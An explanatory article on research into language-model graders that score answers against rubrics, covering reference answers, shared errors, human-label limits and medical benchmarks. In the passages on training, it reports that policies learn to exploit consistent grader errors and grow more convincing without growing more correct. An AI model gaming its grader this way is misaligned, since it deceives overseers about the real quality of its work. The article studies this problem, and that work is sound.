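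The choice of grader can matter more than either setting. In another test, Pan and colleagues had three graders check the same answers from one small model. When the graders checked the whole list of criteria at once and gave no reasons, the model scored 80% with GPT-4o as the grader and 55% with GPT-5.1. When they checked one criterion at a time and gave reasons, the scores ranged from 62% to 74%.

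Professional documents are also hard to grade, because a grader may have to open spreadsheets and trace formulas. For *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), two bankers judged 2,464 criteria for work on 24 investment-banking tasks. The bankers agreed on 92.1%, and a senior reviewer settled the rest. Because 66.3% of the criteria were met, the paper reports F1 for the "not met" verdicts instead of raw agreement.

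The researchers' own grader, an agent that opens the files and runs code to inspect them, scored 0.864 with Gemini 3 Flash as its model. If its precision and recall were equal, it would wrongly credit about 14% of the unmet criteria. Unlike RuVerBench, this test includes criteria that depend on unstated knowledge, such as accounting conventions, but the grader is given a written guide to help with these.

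### Would a second opinion help?

Many grading errors recur when the call is repeated, so taking a majority vote doesn't remove them as it would most random errors. In *Rubricon*, GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs, so another run would seldom correct a mistake. Peng and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B nine times on a sample of the coding logs. On about a fifth of the criteria, it was wrong more often than right. A single call on these criteria gave the correct verdict only about one time in ten, so voting makes the verdicts worse.

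A different grader has a better chance of catching the error. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding logs. GPT-5.4 was the strictest of the three on the logs, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the strictest on the reports.

Even so, the errors are probably not independent. If overlap means the errors two graders share divided by all the errors either one makes, two graders that each made independent errors on 8% of criteria would overlap by only about 4%. That is a quarter of the overlap the researchers found on the reports.

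*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports a much stronger tendency for graders to make the same mistakes. A decision model is a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer, without an explanation. The paper compares two of them, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language models on 5,003 human-labeled pairs of an answer and a criterion.

Two of the nine data sets use met-or-not-met criteria. One of them, RiceChem, tests whether students' chemistry answers contain particular points. Each of the five graders matched the teaching assistants' labels on only 76% to 81% of its verdicts. On a sample of HealthBench criteria, the range was 70% to 80%.

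The other seven data sets mostly use rating scales. The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each and checked how the three language models had rated the same items. The language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), whereas about 50% would be expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%. More expensive models from the same vendors also repeated most of these errors.

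Some of these errors may be problems with the labels, because human raters disagreed on 62 of the 72 Jev errors that had several ratings. The result covers only the most confident errors, so it is compatible with the low overall overlap in RuVerBench. A second grader can catch many mistakes, but it is least useful where the first is confidently wrong.

### Are strong graders already good enough?

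Careless matching is arguably nearly solved for anyone who can afford a strong grader. On RuVerBench, the best models were about as accurate as trained annotators, who needed about 500 hours. The benchmark tested graders from spring 2026, and newer ones are probably better.

Even a small model can grade reliably when the texts are short and the criteria are clear. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026) had graders decide whether an image caption supported, contradicted or omitted each stated detail. Qwen3-8B reached a kappa of 0.89 with human labels, compared with 0.94 between the human annotators. Contradictions were the hardest to classify, with an F1 score of 0.87 for the model and 0.92 for people.

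Whether this is good enough depends on how people use the verdicts. An occasional error matters little when a developer averages thousands of verdicts to compare two models, as long as the grader is equally lenient toward both. Errors matter more in training, because a policy can learn to exploit an error that the grader makes consistently.

Strong graders are also expensive to use in training. In the medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, five passes over 12,519 prompts, with 16 answers per prompt, produced about a million answers to grade. The researchers give cost as one reason weak graders remain common. Even their strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, gave an estimated 18% of its medical credit to criteria that the panel considered unmet.

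The headline scores also weight all grading errors equally, so crediting an answer that omits one item from a list counts as much as crediting one that recommends a tenfold overdose. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that a grader catches dangerous mistakes.

Good results on RuVerBench and on image captions come from criteria that a grader can check by reading. These results don't show how it will handle a criterion such as "gives the correct dose".

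## Can a grader check a claim when it does not know the answer?

A grader that isn't told the correct dose must rely on what it learned in training to apply the criterion "gives the correct dose". Researchers have measured how well this works by giving graders the correct answer in some trials and withholding it in others. Without the answer, graders do little better than chance on questions they would have answered wrongly themselves.

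In most of these experiments, the grader judges a whole answer as correct or incorrect. This is like grading with the single criterion "the answer is correct", so the results are a fair guide to how graders apply any criterion that requires correctness without stating what is correct.

### Questions the grader gets wrong itself

For *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), financial professionals wrote 80 two-question conversations, with a worked reference answer for each of the 160 questions. One question asks how a two-year telephone lease with payments of $3,000, $9,000 and $9,000 affects the accounts for 2023. The reference answer spreads the $21,000 evenly over the two years and charges nine months of it, $7,875, to 2023. An answer that charges only the $3,000 paid that year would look plausible but be wrong.

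The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark, MT-Bench, and collected 1,200 answers from six models. Three people labeled each answer using the reference, and marked it incorrect if it contained any error. All three gave the same clear verdict on 54% of the answers, and the researchers dropped 14% as ambiguous. In the labels published as Hugging Face's *No Free Labels* collection, one of the three annotators was unsure even about GPT-4o's explanation of a textbook topic, the two-stage discount model, which is a standard way to value a stock.

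Five of the six models then graded answers. Each had also answered the questions itself, so the researchers could separate the questions it got right from those it did not. The table shows each grader's kappa with the human labels when it judged one answer at a time.

| Grader | Questions it got right: no reference | With reference | Questions it got wrong: no reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
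| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

A reference answer raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.16 to 0.81 when it graded questions it had answered incorrectly. It could read and compare those answers well enough once it had the right one, so most of its error did not come from the questions being harder to grade. Supplying the reference answer is the same test as writing the correct dose into a criterion and grading again.

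The reference also helped on questions that the grader had answered correctly, so a model that can produce the right answer evidently doesn't always use it when grading. Having the grader write its own answer first doesn't replace the reference, because that answer is wrong on the questions where the grader needs help. When GPT-4o used its own answers as references, its kappa was 0.52 on the questions it had answered correctly and 0.13 on the others.

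A weak grader with good reference answers did better than a strong grader without them. With references, Qwen2.5-7B reached a kappa of about 0.55 on both kinds of question, even though it had answered only 46% of the finance questions correctly. GPT-4o had answered 68% correctly, but without references its kappa was only 0.46 on one kind and 0.16 on the other. Judging by these results, money is better spent on reference answers than on a larger grader.

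These graders are old, but small models still depend on an answer key. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tests graders on calculations about perovskite solar cells, where the correct results are known from computation. With the answer key, Qwen3-8B correctly judged 85.0% of 4,530 answers. Without the key, neither it nor a 14-billion-parameter model could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones.

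Even with the answer key, Qwen3-8B accepted 17.0% of the wrong answers. The paper's error rates imply that only about a fifth of the answers were right, so about 42% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

### Why missing knowledge turns into credit

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found that a grader that doesn't know the answer tends to err toward giving credit. In experiments covering three languages, they first tested what each grader knew about the task, then varied whether the prompt contained a reference answer and where. Without one, the graders credited too many wrong answers. Adding one reversed 85% of the verdicts in the most extreme case, and a comparison with human labels on a subset showed that the changes were generally for the better.

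One likely reason is that a wrong answer often looks like a right one. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 graders rated answers to 5,000 prompts. Without a reference, their ratings clustered near the top of the scale. The paper's explanation is that most answers seem strong in isolation. The graders rated general quality, so the ratings are only indirect evidence about correctness. But the explanation fits the adrenaline example, since "inject 5 mg" is as fluent and specific as "inject 500 micrograms".

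Letting the grader decline to judge doesn't solve the problem. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) ran four graders on short factual answers and let them return "cannot judge". Between 79% and 89% of the answers that received this verdict were correct, so counting "cannot judge" as "not met" would make most of those verdicts false negatives.

### What a reference answer can and cannot fix

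A reference answer has to be correct, but who wrote it matters less. Krumdick and colleagues compared several kinds of reference on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, pooling the results of all five graders. Kappa was 0.69 with references written by people and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers, which people had verified. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that people had edited to contain a mistake.

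An expert can reasonably save time by checking a model's reference answer instead of writing one, but skipping the check is risky. MT-Bench came with GPT-4's reference answers to its 40 mathematics and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues found a wrong result or invalid reasoning in 15 of those answers.

A correct reference can also mislead the grader if other answers are equally good. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports a test on 500 pairs in which a grader reached a balanced accuracy of 0.645 without help, 0.852 with the relevant background knowledge and 0.919 with the reference answer instead. The last score was easier to reach because the correct answers in that test repeated the reference. In the paper's results on summaries, where many wordings are acceptable, a reference seems to make the grader mark more correct sentences as wrong, although the increase was statistically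 clear under only one of two scoring methods.

Feng and colleagues saw a similar problem with incomplete lists of acceptable answers. A grader that compared 624 answers with these lists wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66. So a reference can turn an overly lenient grader into an overly strict one. But when the list was complete, simple comparison was hard to improve on.

Showing the grader a model answer is risky for a criterion such as "lists at least three symptoms", because the grader might reject a correct symptom that the model answer leaves out.

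### When the grader does not believe the reference

Giving the grader the answer works only if the grader accepts it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by replacing correct reference answers with false ones. In their example, the reference answer to a question about the best goalkeeper is Gianluigi Buffon. They replaced him with either Jens Lehmann, a plausible alternative, or Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. The grader then had to judge an answer naming Buffon and another naming the replacement, strictly against the reference it was given.

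The researchers tested 13 graders on four sets of questions. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on SciQ, a set of science questions where the effect was especially large. Half of the answers match the reference, so guessing would score 50%.

| Grader | Correct reference | Unrelated replacement | Correct reference | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 92.0 | 78.8 |
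| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 99.1 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 91.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 99.0 | 85.2 | 99.2 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 99.4 | 98.1 |

Accuracy fell most on answers that matched the false reference, because the graders rejected them anyway. Lee and colleagues trace this to the graders' own beliefs. Accuracy hardly changed when the false reference was the wrong answer the grader would have given. The effect was also weaker for facts that change quickly, perhaps because the graders held weaker beliefs about them.

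Prompting helped only partly. A firmer instruction reduced GPT-4o's loss on SciQ with unrelated replacements from 48.7 to 34.1 percentage points. Asking it to reason step by step instead raised the loss to 66.2 points, though it helped slightly with plausible replacements. Larger models weren't consistently better at following instructions, but models trained to reason did much better, and GPT-5 was barely affected.

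It is debatable whether this is a fault, since the grader is right that Joyce John II is not a great goalkeeper. Krumdick and colleagues saw graders overrule a faulty reference and reach the correct verdict. The danger arises when the grader's own information is wrong or out of date. If a guideline changes a dose and the rubric gives the new one, a grader that relies on the old dose may reject correct answers.

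This also makes it harder to interpret the result of writing the correct dose into the criterion. If the grader still makes the error, it may have read carelessly, or it may have read the dose and rejected it as wrong.

### Criteria written by professionals

Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *ProfBench*, studied grading in fields where answering requires professional training. They recruited 38 specialists, who wrote 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, with about 15 to 60 criteria per task. The specialists then judged reports by three models against those criteria, which produced 7,347 verdicts.

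One criterion for a finance task about IFFIm, a fund that raises money on capital markets for vaccines, is that the report "states that a breach of IFFIm's liquidity policy could negatively impact IFFIm's rating profile". Someone without financial training could look for that statement. The grader sees the report and the criterion but not the original task, because the specialists had to write criteria that work on their own.

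Wang and colleagues rank graders by macro-F1 minus a penalty for favoring some models' reports over others. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 78.2%, and GPT-4.1 scored 75.4%, the highest among graders that answer without reasoning first. The open-weight GPT-OSS-120B scored only 1.5 points below Gemini and cost $0.50, compared with Gemini's $41.46. Very small models did much worse. GPT-4.1-nano scored 20.8 points below GPT-4.1-mini, which was only 0.5 points below the full GPT-4.1.

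The paper's subtitle describes the rubrics as requiring professional knowledge "to answer and judge". The scores support the claim about answering better than the claim about judging. If judging required deep knowledge of each field, the largest models should have had a clearer lead. The specialists had probably already put most of that knowledge into the criteria.

Still, even the best of these 2025 models fell well short of perfect, while specialists who re-labeled 1,127 of the verdicts agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.912). It is unclear from the scores how much of the shortfall came from careless reading and how much from missing knowledge. Extended reasoning helped most in physics, in chemistry and on style criteria such as rounding every stock price to two decimal places, which suggests that some of the shortfall came from not working through the steps.

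### Mistakes that the grader and the policy share

A grader with gaps in its knowledge could still catch many of a policy's errors if the policy had different gaps. But the two may share gaps, because models learn from much the same text and a developer may use closely related models for both roles. If both have learned the same outdated drug dose, for example, the grader will approve when the policy recommends it.

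Krumdick and colleagues tested this most directly by having models grade their own answers. On average, the models were more likely to pass a wrong answer if they had written it themselves. The gap was especially large when they had no reference answer or used their own as the reference, and it was smaller when a human had written the reference.

Different models share mistakes too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports that the classifier Jev gave the wrong verdict on 92 HealthBench items, and that three language models repeated 55.8% of those verdicts, compared with the 27.5% expected if the errors were independent. This covers all of Jev's errors on those items, not just its most confident ones. Combining the three language models, by majority vote or by taking their middle rating on scales, did not beat the most accurate single grader on any data set.

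Peng and colleagues found much less overlap on RuVerBench, partly because of how they measured it. Another possible reason is that reading mistakes are more random than gaps in medical knowledge.

Training can make the problem worse, since it rewards whatever the grader fails to catch. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) found that policies trained against graders with no reference answer became better at convincing the grader without becoming more correct. The same thing happened without training when Zhou used the grader to pick the best of several answers in coding and competition mathematics.

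Zhou also points out that a grader's pass rate can exceed the true accuracy by at most 1 minus that accuracy, because a grader can't pass more than 100% of the answers. If 90% are correct, the pass rate can be at most 10 points too high, but if only 25% are correct, it can be 75 points too high. The score can therefore be most inflated for policies that still get most of their questions wrong.

### How many human labels can a grader save?

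Developers who distrust a grader can correct its scores with a small number of human labels. Suppose a grader passes 85% of 100,000 answers, and experts label another 1,000 that the grader has also judged. If the grader's pass rate on those 1,000 is 5 points higher than the experts', the corrected estimate for the 100,000 is 80%. This estimate is right on average, but its precision depends on how closely the grader's verdicts match the experts' labels.

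Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved a limit on how much a grader can reduce the need for human labels. Let *b* be the share of the evaluated model's answers that are correct, and *A* the share on which the grader agrees with the true labels. If *A* is at least 0.5 but no greater than *b*, the grader can at most halve the number of human labels needed for a given precision, however many verdicts it gives.

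The proof has two steps. The first uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a general limit on the precision of estimates that are right on average. It shows that an optimally weighted version of the correction described above can't be improved on, and that the most it can achieve is

value of each human label ≤ 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the true labels. The second step searches for the highest value of ρ² that is possible when *A* is no greater than *b*. The authors vary the grader's accuracy on wrong answers, its overall agreement and its distance behind the model, and check every point where a maximum could lie. The value approaches 1/2 but never exceeds it, which makes each label worth at most two.

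An example shows why the limit is so low. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the grader judges 900 of the answers correctly. The grader then makes 100 mistakes, as many as there are wrong answers. In the best case, it catches all 100 wrong answers but also rejects 100 correct ones, so only half of its rejections are justified. Here ρ² is 0.44, and 1,000 human labels with unlimited grader verdicts are worth about as much as 1,800 human labels alone.

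Shared mistakes make the saving much smaller. On yes-or-no questions, a weaker grader might be wrong wherever the model is wrong. It would then approve all of the model's errors and reject only correct answers, and it would increase the value of human labels by at most 12.5%. If a developer used such a grader without correction to compare models that are all strictly better than it, the grader would rank them in reverse order, because each additional correct answer would be another disagreement with the grader.

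Dorner and colleagues found less extreme distortions in practice. When they used Llama 3 70B's answers as the answer key for MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which that model is 79% accurate, the ranking of ten leading models still changed considerably. With yes-or-no scores, the estimated saving stayed below a factor of two on three benchmarks, except when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B.

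The theorem covers only how much work it takes to estimate an average score from randomly sampled answers, not the reliability of a single verdict or the value of a grader in training. It also stops applying once the grader is more accurate than the model, which may happen when the grader has a reference answer or when judging is easier than answering. In a more general version that covers this case, the limit rises from two to four if the grader makes half as many mistakes as the model.

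Many training runs fall outside the theorem for another reason. At the start of Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, even the weak grader agreed with the reference panel far more often than the policy met a criterion, so the factor-of-two limit doesn't apply.

### Is checking easier than answering?

A grader can sometimes check a solution without being able to solve the problem. Wang and colleagues give the example of Sudoku, where anyone who knows the rules can verify a finished grid that took an expert hours to fill. Some answers in other fields also include the evidence needed to check them. For example, a grader can follow a calculation line by line, and to some extent a proof.

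Nothing in a dose of "5 mg" shows that it is wrong, so the person checking it needs the same fact as the person who wrote it. Krumdick and colleagues' results suggest that many finance questions are more like the dose than the Sudoku. When GPT-4o had to pick the correct answer from two, on questions it had got wrong, its kappa was only 0.30. That was higher than its 0.16 on single answers, but far below its 0.83 on the same pairs with a reference.

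A better reply is that current models know far more than GPT-4o did. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions from many disciplines. It had tools that the usual grading prompt doesn't provide. Even so, a model at that level surely knows the adrenaline dose and most of what ordinary medical or financial criteria assume.

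This greatly reduces the number of questions a grader can't answer. It probably helps less with the questions that remain, which are also the ones a policy of similar ability is most likely to get wrong.

It also does little for training runs that use cheaper graders, which know less. When criteria can be self-contained, a developer can pay once for an expert or a frontier model to write them, then use a cheap grader to compare responses against them.

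## How well do graders check medical criteria?

OpenAI released HealthBench with a test for graders. The test has 29,511 cases, each with a conversation, a model's answer and one criterion. For each case, two to five physicians judged whether the answer met the criterion. The test uses only 34 criteria, each of which applies to many conversations, whereas physicians wrote most HealthBench criteria for a single conversation.

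In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed all 60,896 labels from 186 physicians and found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Almost all cases have exactly two labels, and 77% of the labels are "met". So in 100 typical cases, both physicians say "met" in about 66, both say "not met" in about 12, and they disagree in the other 22. This means that when one physician says an answer fails a criterion, the other disagrees nearly half the time. False positives are therefore hard to count, because identifying them requires the "not met" labels, which are less reliable than the "met" labels.

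In 2025, GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.709 on this test. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.698 for Gemma-4-31B, a newer open-weight model. It also reports 0.672 for physicians, each compared with colleagues who judged the same case. By this measure, both models agree with physicians slightly more than physicians agree with each other.

Borgohain and Mariathas attribute GPT-4.1's score mainly to disagreement between the physicians, since no grader can agree with both when they differ. This explanation is only partly convincing, because graders also contradict physicians who agree with each other. With the proportions above, a grader that followed the physicians wherever they agreed and guessed at random elsewhere would score about 0.84. Some of the physicians' agreement is luck, though, and a third physician might have dissented.

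In *MAM-AI*, Ren (2026) compared five graders on 6,853 of the labeled HealthBench cases because he needed one to evaluate an offline assistant he was building for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. The table covers the cases on which the physicians agreed.

| Grader | Agreement overall | Met criteria wrongly rejected | Unmet criteria wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "met" | 85.2% | 0% | 100% |
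| Llama-4 Maverick | 88.7% | 3.7% | 55.4% |
| Nemotron-253B | 87.4% | 7.1% | 44.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.6% | 16.0% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 79.1% | 19.3% | 30.5% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 29.9% | 18.1% |

Llama-4 Maverick has the highest overall agreement with physicians, but it passes more than half of the answers that they agreed had failed. GPT-5 passes only 18% of those answers but rejects 30% of the ones physicians accepted, so its overall agreement is lower than that of a grader that gives verdicts without reading anything. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B both have a balanced accuracy of 76%. Ren chose GPT-OSS-120B, partly because it marks criteria as met about as often as physicians do. That makes it a sensible choice for estimating an average score, but it still passes almost a third of the failed answers.

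### What the 34 criteria ask

HealthBench groups its conversations by theme, and the shared criteria follow the same themes. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), these criteria include recognizing emergencies and sending the user to get care, asking for missing details, expressing uncertainty when the evidence is weak, and adjusting the language for a layperson or a professional.

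The requirements in the shared criteria mostly concern behavior. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify them as factual, procedural or normative, and the majority vote was normative for about 70%. The models agreed only moderately on individual items, but each classified most of the requirements as normative, with estimates ranging from 71% to 91%.

A grader needs some medical judgment to decide whether chest pain calls for an ambulance, but this test rarely requires knowledge of drug doses, blood test cut-offs or which medicines are unsafe in pregnancy. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a grader can recognize a wrong dose, a wrong diagnosis or a missed contraindication (a reason not to give a patient a particular treatment).

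A grader can also be strict on the shared criteria and lenient on the others. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B answer the HealthBench questions and graded the answers with two open-weight models. They compared the results with OpenAI's published scores for the same model, which used GPT-4.1 as the grader.

| Grader | Full benchmark | Hard questions | Shared criteria only |
|---|---|---|---|
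| GPT-4.1 | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

As a grader, Gemma gives scores 6.9 points higher than GPT-4.1 does on the full benchmark and 11.6 points higher on the hard questions, but 6.4 points lower on the shared criteria. So it must be more lenient on the criteria written for individual questions. Qwen3-30B-A3B's scores are almost identical to GPT-4.1's on the shared criteria but more than twice as high on the hard questions, so checking only the shared criteria would miss the difference.

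Gemma and GPT-4.1 graded different answers, because Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues generated new ones. This probably explains little of the difference. They ran the model at low reasoning effort, and Gemma still gave it a higher score on the full benchmark than GPT-4.1 had given it at high effort. A bigger limitation is that no physician checked these question-specific verdicts, so it is unclear whether Gemma is too lenient, GPT-4.1 is too strict, or both.

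### Criteria written for one question

Mahmoud and colleagues also compared graders with medical experts on question-specific criteria, using about 3,220 expert labels on answers to 100 medical prompts. They mainly wanted to find out whether their reference panel could replace human graders. Against these labels, GPT-4o-mini reached a macro-F1 of 76.3, while GPT-OSS-120B and the three panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9.

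When experts supply the reference verdicts, the weak grader trails the strong ones by only about four points. The gap was much larger when the panel supplied them. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the expert labels cover different rubrics and older answers, from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. Still, GPT-OSS-120B agrees with the experts about as well as the panel members do. Counting a criterion as unmet only when the whole panel rejects it gives 80.5, no better than a single strong model. The strong graders may read criteria similarly to each other but differently from the experts. If so, comparing one of them with the others overstates its accuracy.

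Hisada and colleagues tested newer graders on their Japanese adaptation of HealthBench. Two physicians judged one answer in each of 77 conversations, and physicians on the research team led the settling of disagreements, which left 997 labeled criteria. Before that, the two physicians had agreed on 75.6% of the 911 criteria whose wording stayed the same, with a kappa of 0.51.

The best graders probably come close to a single physician. Against the settled labels, from which disagreements have been removed, nine grader configurations had balanced F1 scores from 0.795 (GPT-6.1-Sol) to 0.851 (Qwen3.8-27B), with Claude Opus 5.5 at 0.850. The two physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898 against the same labels, though this comparison favors them because their own votes shaped the labels. They scored only 0.756 against each other, which is lower than any grader's score, but comparing the two is unfair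 to the physicians because their score includes the disagreements that the settled labels leave out.

Turning on extended reasoning made Qwen3.8-27B slightly worse, at 0.820 to 0.825. All nine configurations gave the answers lower scores than the settled labels did. So current graders are not always lenient, and a developer who corrects for leniency without first checking that the grader is lenient could make the scores less accurate.

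*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests graders on criteria closer to doses and diagnoses. It has 2,500 Chinese clinical cases with 30 criteria each, and many of the case-specific criteria name drugs and doses, laboratory thresholds or guidelines. GPT-5.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.759 on 82,500 verdicts labeled by physicians. Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model that the researchers had trained on about 52,000 physician verdicts, reached 0.826.

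An 8-billion-parameter model is unlikely to have more medical knowledge than GPT-5.1, but it could learn from the training labels how much detail physicians require before they call a criterion met. GPT-5.1 was the stricter of the two graders. Much of the disagreement between graders and physicians on these criteria may therefore be about how much detail is enough. The researchers split the training and test data by which model had written the answers. The result therefore shows that the small grader works on answers from new models, but it is weaker evidence that the grader would work on new cases.

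### Planting an error in a good answer

Comparing a grader with human labels tests it only on the mistakes the answers happen to contain. If few answers give a wrong dose, a grader can agree closely with the human labels without ever catching one. A more direct test is to put an error into a good answer and see whether the score falls.

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, inserted 13 kinds of clinical error into AI answers. OpenAI's o3 first answered 500 questions from HealthBench, along with questions from HealthBench Professional, which uses clinicians' own conversations with chatbots, and *LiveMedBench* (2026), whose rubrics are machine-made. Two models then decided which errors could plausibly occur in each answer. Another model inserted one error and left the rest of the answer unchanged, for example by raising a blood-pressure target from 130/80 to 135/85. A program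 checked the edit, and a further model checked that the error was present and could affect diagnosis or treatment. No step took the rubric into account, so the criteria might or might not cover the error.

Twelve clinical reviewers, five of them doctors, examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs. In 80% of their judgments, the planted error would change the diagnosis or the patient's management.

The most common result on all three benchmarks was a tie, in which the damaged answer got the same score as the original. Paired AUROC measures the share of pairs in which the original scores higher, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is chance. HealthBench had the highest value, 0.599, which means the original won only about 20 percentage points more often than it lost. HealthBench Professional was close to chance. It has about 2 criteria per question, compared with 11 in the HealthBench sample, so an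 error is more likely to be one that no criterion covers.

The original scored higher than the altered version in most pairs for only 3 of the 13 kinds of error. Rubrics often had criteria covering bad treatments and failures to send a patient for urgent care. Wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors that affected scores least, even though the reviewers agreed that they could change a patient's care.

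Farrow and colleagues attribute these misses mainly to the rubrics rather than the grader, because the rubrics often had no criterion covering the planted error. They also regraded about 2,000 HealthBench pairs with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2, and ties were the most common result with those graders too.

General criteria, such as a requirement that the answer be accurate, separated damaged answers from undamaged ones less well than question-specific criteria did, with an AUROC of 0.54 against 0.61. When a criterion requires accuracy and the grader still passes a damaged answer, the cause must be careless reading or missing knowledge.

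An experiment with a different set of answers supports the second explanation. Three models of different strength graded 490 pairs of answers, each pair containing a correct and a false answer to the same medical question. The stronger models did much better than the weaker ones when they used a single generic rubric, but the gap was smaller when they used detailed rubrics that stated the expected facts.

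Detailed rubrics still had an AUROC of only 0.792 on the hardest false answers. The false answer scored higher than the correct one in roughly a fifth of the pairs, even though the model that wrote the rubrics had been given background information about the right answer. Removing the criteria that checked facts lowered AUROC to 0.662 and raised the share of ties from 3.6% to 39%.

Most of the planted errors were detectable. Farrow and colleagues ran a separate checker on 380 HealthBench pairs that had tied. The checker breaks an answer into claims and searches for evidence on each one. It flagged the planted error in about 78% of the pairs. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers, but nobody verified those answers, so it is unclear how many of these flags were false alarms.

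All of these results concern whole scores. To measure false positives directly, a researcher would have to change an answer so that it contradicts one criterion but still mentions its topic, then record the grader's verdict on that criterion. Such tests are rare in medicine. Farrow and colleagues cite an earlier study that planted errors contradicting the rubric, but it did so to compare methods of writing rubrics, not to test graders.

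### Do graders object to the same things as clinicians?

A grader can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, so it helps to compare reasons as well as verdicts. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares both for completeness, meaning whether an answer leaves out something a patient needs to know. One of its two data sets has 540 answers to questions about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. Clinicians had listed the omissions in these answers and rated how harmful each one was.

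Three graders (Llama 3.3 70B, the medically trained OpenBioLLM-70B and GPT-5 Mini) could barely tell complete answers from incomplete ones in this set, with AUROCs from 0.49 to 0.56. When a grader and the clinicians both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched in only 24.6% of cases. In one example about exercise during pregnancy, the clinician called the answer incomplete because it didn't warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the grader's reason was that it didn't list warning signs and conditions that make exercise unsafe, such as preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure.

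This task is harder than applying a physician's criterion, because the graders had to identify for themselves what was missing. The study's other data set, drawn from HealthBench, is weaker evidence because its "clinician" labels came from GPT-4.1 applying the physicians' criteria. Even so, the mismatch in reasons suggests that matching verdicts can be based on different faults.

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues report a much smaller audit of their training data, in which a clinician found six factual errors and four hallucinations. Two language models that checked the data found three of the errors and one of the hallucinations. Ten items are far too few to estimate an error rate, but the result fits the pattern in the planted-error tests.

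### What is correct when physicians disagree?

Borgohain and Mariathas tested whether medicine's open questions explain the split labels, using tags that physicians had given to some of the conversations. The physicians split on 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was real medical ambiguity, practically the same as where there was no uncertainty (13.2%). They split on 28.0% of cases where information was missing or the question was unclear.

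Physicians disagree more about how to handle an incomplete question than about unsettled medicine. For example, one physician might want the answer to ask for the patient's age first, while another is satisfied with general advice. But missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and differences in how strict physicians are explain little of the variation in their labels. Some of the remaining variation may arise because the same physician would judge an answer differently on another day. HealthBench can't be used to measure this because no physician labeled the same case twice.

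Farrow and colleagues' reviewers disagreed mostly about overconfidence, invented evidence, unsupported extra diagnoses and unnecessary trips to the emergency room. They did not have this difficulty with clear factual errors, such as wrong doses and thresholds. The HealthBench grader test thus concentrates on behavior, where a correct verdict is hardest to define, and provides little evidence about doses, where physicians would seldom disagree.

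A correct verdict also depends on where the patient is. In Hisada and colleagues' study, a rubric for a patient with chest pain, taken from a Brazilian conversation, required the answer to give Brazilian emergency numbers. When the rubric was translated into Japanese without other changes, none of 54 answers met this criterion. After physicians changed the number to 119, the correct one in Japan, 48 did. The grader had applied the translated criterion correctly, but its verdicts would have penalized answers that gave a patient in Japan the right number.

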